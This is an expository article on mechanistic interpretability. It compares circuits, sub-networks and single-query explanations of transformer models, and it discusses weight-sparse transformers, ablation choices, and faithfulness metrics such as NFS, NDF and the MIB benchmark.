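# Measuring the interpretability of a model's parts instead of the whole model

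## Whole models, sub-networks and single queries as things to interpret

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining its parameters and internal activity. Developers write a language model's training procedure, but training produces the methods the model uses to add two numbers or pick a name to end a sentence. Those methods are spread over millions or billions of parameters, and researchers have to recover them afterwards. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the difference between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it the "interpretability gap".

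*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that reverse-engineered a small model's behaviour on every input in its training distribution, but calls doing the same for language models "currently intractable". Most researchers therefore study one narrow task at a time, and some now study one prompt at a time. Whether a piece of a model is easier to interpret than the whole model depends on what counts as a piece and what "easier" means.

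### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that a head working at the last word can fetch something from a name ten words back. Feed-forward layers, which the literature often calls MLPs, transform the vector at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total known as the residual stream. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the total after layer $\ell$ is

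$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the initial vector and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and feed-forward layers so far. From the final total the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

Each component's output stays in the total, so every later component receives it as input. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one. GPT-2 Small, released by OpenAI in 2019 and the standard model to study in this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Its graph has 32,491 edges if each head is given three separate inputs: a query and a key, which together determine which positions the head attends to, and a value, which determines what it copies. *Query Circuits* (Wu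 and Barez, 2025) uses this figure and gives 386,713 edges for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model that is still tiny by present standards.

The researcher chooses how fine to make the graph, and any count of parts depends on that choice. Conmy and colleagues explain that a node can be a whole feed-forward layer or a single neuron, and that an attention head can be one node or a separate node for each token position.

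### Mary, John and the drink

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. The researchers generated similar sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and items, and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

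A model can solve the task by listing the names so far, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven groups, carry out something like this procedure. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record its position. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) copy that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to John. The name movers then copy "Mary" towards the output. The remaining groups help with these steps, replace the name movers when those are disabled, or make the right answer less likely.

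A circuit is a set of components and connections that someone claims produces a behaviour. The measured size of Wang and colleagues' circuit depends on the unit counted. Its 26 heads make up 18% of the model's 144 heads, but they report the circuit as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, since most of the heads matter at only one or two places in the sentence.

### Switching parts off

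Showing that a head matters requires ablation, which means switching the head off and observing the effect. The simplest version sets the head's output to zero, but this gave Wang and colleagues noisy results. They suggest that later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant, so setting it to zero removes more than the information under study. They instead replaced the output with its average over other sentences from the same template, each with three unrelated names in it ("When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to"). This keeps the information about grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

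Another option is to insert the component's value from one particular other prompt, usually called the corrupted prompt. Conmy and colleagues prefer this, citing an argument that zeros and averages both push a model into states it would never reach by itself. The choice of value can determine the result. On two tiny transformers that implement known algorithms and whose correct circuits were known, their circuit-finding algorithm, ACDC, did poorly with corrupted-prompt values but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

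Activation patching applies the idea to a single edge. One runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores every activation. One then runs it on the original prompt, overwrites the signal on that one edge with the stored value, lets everything downstream compute as usual, and notes how far the output has moved. In symbols, the effect of edge $e$ is

$$\left| L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(e = e_{\text{corr}})) - L(x_{\text{clean}}) \right|,$$

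where $L$ is the metric, such as the logit difference, and "do" marks the overwriting. Researchers usually average this over many pairs of prompts. When Wang and colleagues patched the direct route from each head to the output, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching three of them made the logit difference drop sharply, and these turned out to be the name movers. Patching two others made it rise.

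The trouble is the bill. Each edge needs a fresh run of the model on each prompt, so scoring all of GPT-2 Small's edges on a hundred prompts takes more than three million runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, substitute an estimate, the attribution score:

$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

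The bracket is how much patching would change the signal on the edge, and the gradient is how sensitive the metric is to a very small change in that signal. Two forward passes and one backward pass give both quantities for every edge at once. To build a circuit, one keeps the $k$ edges whose scores are largest in magnitude.

The method is less accurate on single edges because it treats a curve as a straight line. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that estimated effects matched true ones only weakly, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. For the outlying edges they examined, the estimate overstated the effect. Averaged over three tasks, the method's ranking of edges still recovered circuits previously found by hand better than ACDC did, although ACDC measures true effects. Syed and colleagues admit that these hand-found circuits are an imperfect benchmark. Later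 work mostly uses a refinement that averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted prompt and the original. No score for single edges accounts for combinations, because the effect of corrupting two edges together is not the sum of their separate effects, as Wu and Barez point out.

### What a part carries

Edge scores locate the components that matter for an answer, but they don't show what those components compute. However much of the model is pruned, this remains difficult to work out because many neurons, the individual units inside a feed-forward layer, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection to one another. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), neurons that each stand for one recognisable thing seem to be rare in large language models.

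The leading explanation is superposition. It assumes that a network represents a feature of its input, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of its activations. A two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features occurred often, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The pentagon's directions are not perpendicular, so when one feature is present, its neighbours also appear faintly present. But rare features seldom occur together, and the network can filter out much of the interference. Spaces with many dimensions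 can hold far more features this way, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Each neuron then helps store many features.

That demonstration concerns toy networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough for each feature to have its own. Whatever its cause, polysemanticity matters when choosing which unit to interpret, because even a sub-network of a few dozen components can consist of parts that each represent several features.

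Researchers have two common tools for separating the meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a model's activation as a short list of entries from a very large dictionary, then rebuilds the activation from that list. The entries tend to correspond to single concepts more often than neurons do. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Researchers can put it in the layer's place and trace how one dictionary entry affects another. A cross-layer transcoder allows one entry to contribute to several later layers. The result is a replacement model that is more readable than the original. Findings about the replacement apply to the original only to the extent that it imitates the original well, and Wu and Barez object that such substitutes frequently fail to reproduce the model's activations.

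### Four units

One can now ask for an interpretation of any of four things, and arguments about interpretability often slide from one to another.

The whole model is the most demanding of the three to interpret. An explanation of GPT-2 Small as a whole would have to cover every prompt anyone could type into it.

A task circuit covers a dataset of prompts that call for the same skill. The 26 heads are a task circuit, which some papers would call a capability circuit. Someone first has to define the task and write the prompts, which is easy for sentences about Mary and John but much harder for real prompts from a doctor or a programmer.

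A query circuit covers one prompt and the model's answer to it. Finding one requires only that prompt and a corrupted version of it, not a family of similar prompts. Wu and Barez give the example of a multiple-choice question about a man with sarcoidosis and pain in his legs, and they and others have found circuits for single queries of this kind. A query circuit can be accurate for its own prompt without explaining how the model answers any other.

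A carved-out model is a sub-network that someone has removed from a larger model and runs alone. It is easy to confuse with a circuit, which does not run alone. To test a circuit, researchers keep the full model in memory and supply averages or stored values for everything outside the circuit. Syed and colleagues note that all the circuit-finding techniques they studied make the model slower. A carved-out model can be faster and use less compute than the full model because it leaves out the rest of the model. It can also give different answers from the full model, and users would receive those answers.

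### "Has to be better"

A short post by the user rrenaud on the discussion forum LessWrong makes the plainest case for interpreting small units. rrenaud asks whether interpretability might be a spectrum, and proposes that each query to a large model should trigger the creation of a small model, extracted from the large one for that query alone. Interpreting the small model "has to be better", rrenaud writes, than interpreting one that is orders of magnitude bigger. rrenaud also argues that the approach could make commercial sense. If an operator can batch similar queries, the small models would answer faster, and that saving could pay for the work. Writing Python, for example, doesn't require the arithmetic that encodes facts about a town in New Jersey. Developers could also train the large model so that its parts are easier to separate. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues,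 2024) and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) do this for selected capabilities.

An engineer would rather debug a hundred lines of a program than a million, provided the hundred lines still run, do what they did inside the program, and took no longer to find than the rest would take to read. Saying that a sub-network is "better" to interpret than the full model covers at least four claims, and each could be true while the others are false. A fair test would compare the two on the same behaviour, at equal performance, with researchers applying the same tools and effort to each. Barez and colleagues propose an evaluation scheme for the field with five dimensions (faithfulness of attribution, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability), but it doesn't include the size of an explanation or the resources needed to produce it.

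If rrenaud means that the explanation has fewer parts, one could test the claim by counting the nodes or edges a sub-network needs to reach a set level of performance, then comparing that with the full model's count at the same level of detail. Any proper subset is smaller than the whole, so the count is informative only when reported with performance. The claim fails if decent performance requires most of the edges. Even a low count can overstate interpretability, because an edge that carries thirty superposed features still counts as one edge.

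If the claim is that the explanation is faithful, the test is to run the circuit with everything else ablated and check whether it behaves as the full model does. For the sentence about Mary, it should prefer "Mary" to "John" by about the same margin. How much a mismatch matters depends on which model produces the answer. If the large model produces it and the circuit is offered as the reason, a mismatch means that the reason is wrong or incomplete. If a smaller model extracted from the large one produces it, the smaller model's own workings are the reason, whatever the large model would have done. It is then an open question whether the smaller model's answers are good enough to use, and whether anything learnt from it applies to the large model, which is presumably still the one people worry about.

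A small, faithful graph can still mean nothing to the person looking at it, so the claim that readers understand the part better needs a separate test. Researchers can give the part to people, or to language models standing in for them, and ask them to say what it does or predict what it will do on new prompts. Circuit research has mostly measured other things. Syed and colleagues concede that the metrics in use, including their own, "do not precisely capture meaningful human understanding".

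The last possibility is that a small unit takes less work to find and check. With attribution scores, searching for a candidate circuit takes little computation, but confirming it takes further runs of the full model, and labelling its parts takes either people or more computation. The total also depends on how often the work must be repeated. A task circuit, once found, serves every prompt that fits the task, whereas rrenaud's proposal needs a new small model for every query or batch of queries. If explaining one query takes a thousandth of the work of explaining the whole model, the advantage is gone after a thousand queries, assuming the whole model can be explained at all.

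## How few parts are needed to perform a task

Before counting the parts a task needs, researchers must decide how well those parts have to perform it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI chose a permitted error on a simple task, searched for the smallest circuit that stayed within it, and counted the circuit's connections. They used this count as their main measure of interpretability to compare ordinary models with models trained to have small circuits, whereas rrenaud's proposal compares a part with the whole model around it.

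### Training with few connections

A neuron in an ordinary transformer reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one entry of the vector at each position), because almost none of its weights are zero. Gao and colleagues removed nearly all of those connections during training. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the others to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A neuron with a handful of connections can't spread a concept over hundreds of channels, so training favors storing the concept in one place.

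The models otherwise resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers, and all were trained on Python code generated with larger OpenAI models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

### From a task to a number

The researchers wrote 20 tasks by hand, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable holds a set and with `+=` if it holds a string. The paired prompts for these tasks differ only in the detail that decides the answer.

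A node in this study is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one point where a component reads from or writes to a channel of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. In the usual graph of GPT-2 Small, by contrast, one edge could connect two whole attention heads and represent thousands of weights.

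To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues attach a switch to every node. A node that is switched off keeps its average activation over the training text, whatever the prompt. The switches have the same settings for every prompt and every token position, so the result is a task circuit. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so during the search the researchers substitute the gradient of a smooth curve, and they adjust the switches to minimise

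$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(m) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_0,$$

where $m$ is the list of switch settings, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the task, $\lVert m \rVert_0$ is the number of nodes left on, and $\lambda$ sets how much loss one node is worth. A final search then finds the number of nodes that just meets the target.

The standard target is a loss of 0.15. The loss on one prompt is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, so 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86%, while an even guess between two tokens would give 0.69. If $E_t$ is the number of edges in the circuit for task $t$, the model's score is the geometric mean

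$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{20} E_t\right)^{1/20},$$

and lower is better. With a geometric mean, halving a circuit from 1,000 edges to 500 improves the score exactly as much as halving one from 20 to 10, so one sprawling task can't swamp the rest.

The count is an upper bound, because a better search might find a smaller circuit. The procedure removes nodes but the score counts edges, and Gao and colleagues say that removing edges directly would be preferable. They also found that the search leaves a few nodes with almost no effect, which they deleted by hand in the circuits they studied closely, so the search does not show that every node in a circuit is needed. Keeping the nodes with the highest attribution scores, a method from earlier work that takes less compute, gave much larger circuits at every target loss than learning the switches did.

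### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, and the ratio was similar whichever target loss they chose. Stricter targets required more edges in both models.

A circuit that performs a task by itself is sufficient for it, but the model might have other ways of performing the same task. The researchers therefore ran the opposite test, ablating only each circuit's nodes. Performance on the task collapsed, although the nodes were a tiny fraction of the network. The circuits were thus necessary as well as sufficient, at least under this kind of ablation.

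With the total number of parameters held constant, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but made the model worse at predicting code. When the researchers widened the residual stream but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the model predicted code better and had smaller circuits. They point out that a wider model has more possible places for connections and fewer connections per neuron. More training data also improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

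A partial replication supports the main result. Drori, in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and pruned them on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of the Mary and John task, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. On the two tasks with names, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues counted edges. Counting edges favours sparse models because they have few edges everywhere.

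### Closing a quotation mark

Gao and colleagues then chose three circuits that looked simple and analyzed them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges and performs its task almost perfectly.

The model chooses a string's closing quote in two steps. Its vocabulary has one token for an opening bracket followed by a double quote and another for an opening bracket followed by a single quote. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects the start of a string by becoming active on either token. A second neuron classifies the quote, with a positive value for double and a negative value for single. Much later, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the place where the detector was active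 and copies the classifier's value from there. The sign of that value determines which closing quote the model predicts.

One simplification in this account is that the query is constant. To check this, the researchers fixed the query at a constant for all training text, which raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero.

A circuit includes only the edges that matter for its task, but its components also have other connections. The four main components here (two neurons, one channel shared by query and key, and one value channel) have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses 9. Understanding everything these components do would require tracing the other 32. Gao and colleagues think that is few enough that someone might have found this circuit without starting from a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) similarly examine single weights in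 *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*.

### Counting brackets

In the bracket task, the model has to close a Python list with one square bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The circuit is more complicated, and Gao and colleagues did more with it than count its parts.

Each opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head in the third layer has nearly the same interest in every token, so it takes an average of the detector over the whole text so far. With $b$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens, the signal it writes to the residual stream is roughly proportional to

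$$\frac{b}{n}.$$

A later head compares this signal with a threshold. When the signal is high enough, the head pushes the model towards the double bracket.

This is a poor way to count nesting depth, because the signal also falls as the text gets longer, and stray brackets anywhere in the text can raise it. Gao and colleagues predicted two failures from this. First, unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should make the model close the list twice, and they did. Second, if a nested list is long enough, the averaged signal should fall below the threshold and the model should close the list only once. The unpruned model made this second mistake too, and its errors followed the strength of the averaged signal.

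The second test is better evidence than the size of the circuit. The researchers extracted the circuit from ordinary short lists, then used it to predict how the whole model would behave on inputs outside that set. A wrong account of the mechanism could have had just as few edges, but it would probably have failed this test. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so Gao and colleagues infer that the weakness isn't specific to sparse training. That seems right, though a dense model could miscount in long texts for some other reason.

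The bracket circuit also shows that a small part count can depend on a lot of manual simplification. The simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges. To reach it, the researchers removed some components by hand and scaled up others to compensate, which their search can't do. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, and they ran checks to show that the removed components were redundant. The six channels they describe in detail have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The 11 attention channels and 48 neurons left out of the description add another 1,217 edges. The researchers doubt that anyone could make much progress in this case without starting from the task.

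They claim to understand the third circuit only partially. It tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where its value was assigned, and a later head uses the name to find that place and fetch the type. The seven channels involved have 100 edges.

### What the count depends on

Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". On harder tasks, they found concepts spread across several nodes that also did other work. Some nodes also carry information in how active they are, as the bracket signal does, so a label for when a node is active doesn't fully explain it. To see how common this was, they forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values and measured how much performance on the task dropped. The results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights generally lost less performance,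 so they did better on this test of simplicity despite having larger circuits.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) shows that counting weights and counting nodes can lead to different conclusions about whether pruning makes circuits smaller. Zhang took a trained image classifier, deleted 70% or 90% of its weights, retrained the rest to recover accuracy, and extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes of image. The pruned models' circuits were about 3 and 9 times smaller than the original's when measured in weights. They had slightly more nodes, however, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all nodes, when Zhang compared circuits that matched their own models equally well. The circuits had fewer weights because the whole model did, but a person reading them would have no fewer units to understand.

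That result doesn't carry over directly to OpenAI's models, which became sparse during training. Drori trained separate models in nearly the same way, and their circuits had fewer nodes in two of the three tasks. Zhang suggests, but hasn't tested, that training can organise a computation around sparse connections, whereas pruning afterwards removes weights from a computation that is already organised. An edge count still needs a node count beside it whenever one of the models has fewer weights to begin with. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of units as sparse-autoencoder features, so the choice between the two as nodes is less settled than it looked.

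Drori's experiments give a more basic reason for caution, because they show that a circuit's size depends on how it is measured. Setting switched-off nodes to zero instead of to their averages usually made circuits much smaller. For the pronoun task, it cut the circuit from about 100 nodes to about 10. Normalisation also affects circuit size. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each component reads it, so when most nodes are off, the few that remain are amplified. Holding the scale at the full model's values removed this amplification and made the circuits much larger.

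Drori also ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a sentence opening with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, even though there is no reason the model would have learned this rule. The genuine pronoun task took only about 10 nodes at a similar loss. A large network has many sets of nodes that can be switched off, and switching off some of them will produce a desired answer by accident. A low count at a fixed loss is therefore evidence that some small sub-network *can* do the task, but other tests are needed to show whether the model does it that way.

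The permitted loss can change which of two models looks simpler. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then trained them further by reinforcement learning from three different starting points. They ranked the three by circuit size at five loss limits from 0.04 to 0.20, and the ranking changed between 0.04 and 0.08. At any one limit, treating an attention head's query and key as one node or as two didn't change the ranking.

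Two models whose circuits are similar in size may still use different parts. Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights at zero. They grouped each circuit's connections by layer and type and took the ten highest-scoring groups. The overlap between the two sets was 0.163, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.155 for random selection weighted by the same scores. Many attention heads had tied scores, so the overlap between the ten most-used heads depended on how ties were broken. It was 0.666 when the program broke them by listing order and 0.028 when they were broken at random.

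### Reaching models people use

Each of Gao and colleagues' 20 tasks is a choice between two tokens in simple Python. The researchers expect that circuits explaining complex behaviour in more capable models at this level of detail would be extremely large, and they allow that some behaviour may have no simple description. They also couldn't scale their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable. Barez and colleagues still list this as an open problem.

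Sparse models are inefficient partly because of hardware. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. They think sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, so they don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way.

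Their proposed way around this is to train a sparse model as a companion to an existing dense one. Before every attention layer and every feed-forward layer, they place a "bridge", a pair of maps that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training pushes the translations to be accurate. It also pushes the two models to be interchangeable part of the way through. If $f_i$ translates the dense activation $h_i^{\text{d}}$ at layer $i$, and $S_{\geq i}$ is the rest of the sparse model from that layer on, one term of the training loss is

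$$\sum_i \text{KL}\left(y^{\text{d}},\; S_{\geq i}\big(f_i(h_i^{\text{d}})\big)\right),$$

where $y^{\text{d}}$ is the dense model's output and KL measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. A matching term covers runs that start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one. Each run switches models only once, since training on every possible mixture of layers would take too many combinations.

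The researchers tried this on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse companion, they found a channel that recorded the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In a second task, lines beginning with `while` end in a colon, unlike lines beginning with `return`. Changing the corresponding channel shifted the dense model's predictions in the expected direction, but less sharply.

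Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, since they cover only two channels, both picked by hand. The experiments show that a direction found in the sparse model also steers the dense one, but not that the dense model has a circuit of the same shape, or that the companion would remain a good guide to a model thousands of times larger. The researchers suggest training bridges only on a narrow but important set of prompts, such as those where a model might deceive. This would take less computation but explain less of the model's behavior.

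Other groups have since tried to start from existing dense models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that reduces the number of attention connections in a model. In GPT-2, the connections of the sparse version overlapped with those of the original by about 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The low overlap is not a failure, because the stated goal was to reorganise the computation. However, it means that a small circuit found in the sparse model helps rather little in explaining the original.

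Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, stay closer to the original. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. For an input $h$, the output becomes a sum of separate paths,

$$hW \approx \sum_i (h A_{:,i})\, B_{i,:},$$

and each path reads from a few channels and writes to a few. These paths are the units that a circuit keeps or discards. Yan and colleagues first made sure that the replacements they compared had almost the same prediction loss before pruning. On tasks including the one about Mary and John, their circuits then needed fewer edges than circuits built from transcoders to preserve the same performance. Exact factorisations with dense factors needed more edges too, although they reproduced the matrix perfectly, which suggests that the saving comes from the zeros and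 not merely from cutting the matrix into paths.

The largest model they tested was Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, far more than any model Gao and colleagues trained. They replaced only one matrix in it, so the edge count covers a single step of the model's computation. In GPT-2 Small they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices. After some retraining, which used less than 1% as much text, the result predicted text as well as a model they had trained to be sparse from the beginning. The two models had circuits of broadly similar size on two tasks. On the other two, including the Mary and John task, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuits barely hurt performance or even improved it, so those circuits failed the test of necessity that OpenAI's had passed. However, this sparse-trained model is a weak test of OpenAI's original method, because it kept about 32% of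 its weights, compared with 0.1% in OpenAI's sparsest model, and lacked OpenAI's limit on activity.

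## Whether a sub-network computes what the whole model computes

An empty circuit has the fewest edges but explains nothing, so a low edge count means little unless the circuit is also faithful. Drori's nonsense rule about "is" and "when" showed this. Researchers have scored faithfulness in several ways.

Wang and colleagues divided the average logit difference of their 26-head circuit by that of GPT-2 Small and got 87%. This ratio counts any logit difference that would remain without the circuit. If every edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt, the model's output is the same as for that prompt, and it may already lean towards the right answer. Suppose the model scores 4 on the original prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. A circuit that scores 3 has three-quarters of the model's score but has recovered only two of the three points that depend on the information under study.

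Later work therefore uses a scale on which the corrupted run counts as 0 and the full model as 1. Let $m$ be the model's score on the original prompt, $m'$ its score on the corrupted prompt, and $c$ the circuit's score on the original prompt. The straight line that takes $m'$ to 0 and $m$ to 1 is

$$\text{NFS} = \frac{c - m'}{m - m'}.$$

Wu and Barez call this the normalized faithfulness score. For a task circuit, some researchers average over the dataset before dividing and others average after. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of vision-language models, describes the score as typically lying between 0 and 1, though the formula allows values outside that range.

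### Three marketing questions

Wu and Barez tried the score on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using three questions from the marketing section of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They scored each answer as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

| Question | Edges in circuit | Model, original ($m$) | Model, corrupted ($m'$) | Circuit ($c$) | Published NFS |
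|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 |

For question 1, the formula gives $(0.10 + 0.16)/(-0.04 + 0.16) = 0.26/0.12 \approx 2.17$. This differs slightly from the published 2.15 because the table's inputs are rounded, and the same is true for the other two questions. The model gives the right option less probability than an average wrong one, while the circuit gives it more. The circuit therefore does not reproduce the model's behaviour, but it scores more than twice as high as a perfect copy would.

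Corrupting question 2 made the model do better, so both differences in the formula are negative: $(0.09 - 0.39)/(0.17 - 0.39) = -0.30/-0.22 \approx 1.36$. A score above 1 should mean that the circuit outperforms the model, but this circuit does worse. On question 3, the model scores 0.53 even without the key information, which Wu and Barez attribute to factors such as a preference for certain answer positions. The circuit scores far below 0.53, so the formula gives $-0.66/0.43 \approx -1.53$.

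Averaging the scores is even more misleading. The mean of the three published scores is 0.63, which seems fairly good, but two of the three circuits tend toward the opposite output from the model.

Wu and Barez's replacement measures how far the circuit is from the model, in either direction. The distance is $|m - c|$. Dividing it by the size of the gap between the original and corrupted runs puts it on a common scale, capping the result at 1 stops extreme cases from dominating an average, and subtracting it from 1 makes higher scores better:

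$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m - c}{m - m'}\right|,\; 1\right).$$

They call this normalized deviation faithfulness. For question 1, the fraction is $0.14/0.12 \approx 1.17$, which the cap reduces to 1, so the score is 0. For question 2, it is $0.08/0.22 \approx 0.36$, so the score is about 0.64 (0.68 with unrounded inputs). For question 3, it is $1.09/0.43 \approx 2.53$, so the score is again 0. The average drops from 0.63 to 0.23.

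Since $(m - c)/(m - m')$ equals $1 - \text{NFS}$, the new score, NDF, can be computed directly from the old one, NFS. NFS values equally far above and below 1 get the same NDF, and values more than 1 away get 0. This removes the misleading averages but leaves the small denominator in place. The circuit for question 1 misses the model by 0.14 and the circuit for question 3 misses by 1.09, yet both score 0, while a miss of 0.08 on question 2 scores 0.68. If a corrupted prompt barely changes the model's answer, almost any circuit will fail, and the problem may be the prompt rather than the circuit. It is therefore worth printing the raw values of $m$, $m'$ and $c$ beside the score.

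Both formulas also reduce the output to one number. A circuit could match $m$ exactly and still favour a different wrong option than the model does. Comparing the probabilities of all possible next tokens, as Conmy and colleagues do with the KL divergence, would reveal this difference.

### Comparing methods at every size

A circuit's faithfulness depends on how many edges the researcher allows it, so a comparison at one size can flatter whichever method happens to do well there. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, score a method by the whole curve. They have it produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and compute the normalized faithfulness $f$ of each. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

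$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards parts that help with the task, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards circuits that match the model, including any parts of the model that work against the right answer, and 0 is best. Explaining what the model does requires CMD, and Wu and Barez derived their score for single queries from it.

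The benchmark covers the Mary and John task, two-digit arithmetic, simple questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions, in four models of up to 8 billion parameters. Random circuits had distances between 0.68 and 0.75. The best method overall was a refined form of attribution patching that averages gradients. Its distance was 0.04 or less in all four models on the Mary and John task, but 0.22 for Llama-3.1 8B on the harder science questions.

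Measuring every edge's true effect did not reliably beat estimating it. Exact patching scored 0.02 (lower is better) for GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task but 0.49 for the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran this slow method on fewer examples and because, like attribution scores, it ignores combinations of edges. A method that learns to switch many edges on and off together wasn't the best either. Circuits built from whole nodes did worse than circuits built from edges (0.36 against 0.03 in GPT-2 Small), since all of a node's outgoing edges count toward the circuit's size. A method that connects components whose vectors look similar, without any intervention, usually beat random selection, but it did worse on the Mary and John task in Llama (0.84 against 0.74).

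Small circuits matter most for the question of whether a small part of the model will do, but they have little effect on these distances because the integral gives equal weight to equal ranges of $k$. Circuits with more than a tenth of the edges get 90% of the weight. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the entire model would score about 0.75, roughly what random circuits got. A method could fail completely at every size below 3% and still score 0.03 if it were perfect at larger sizes.

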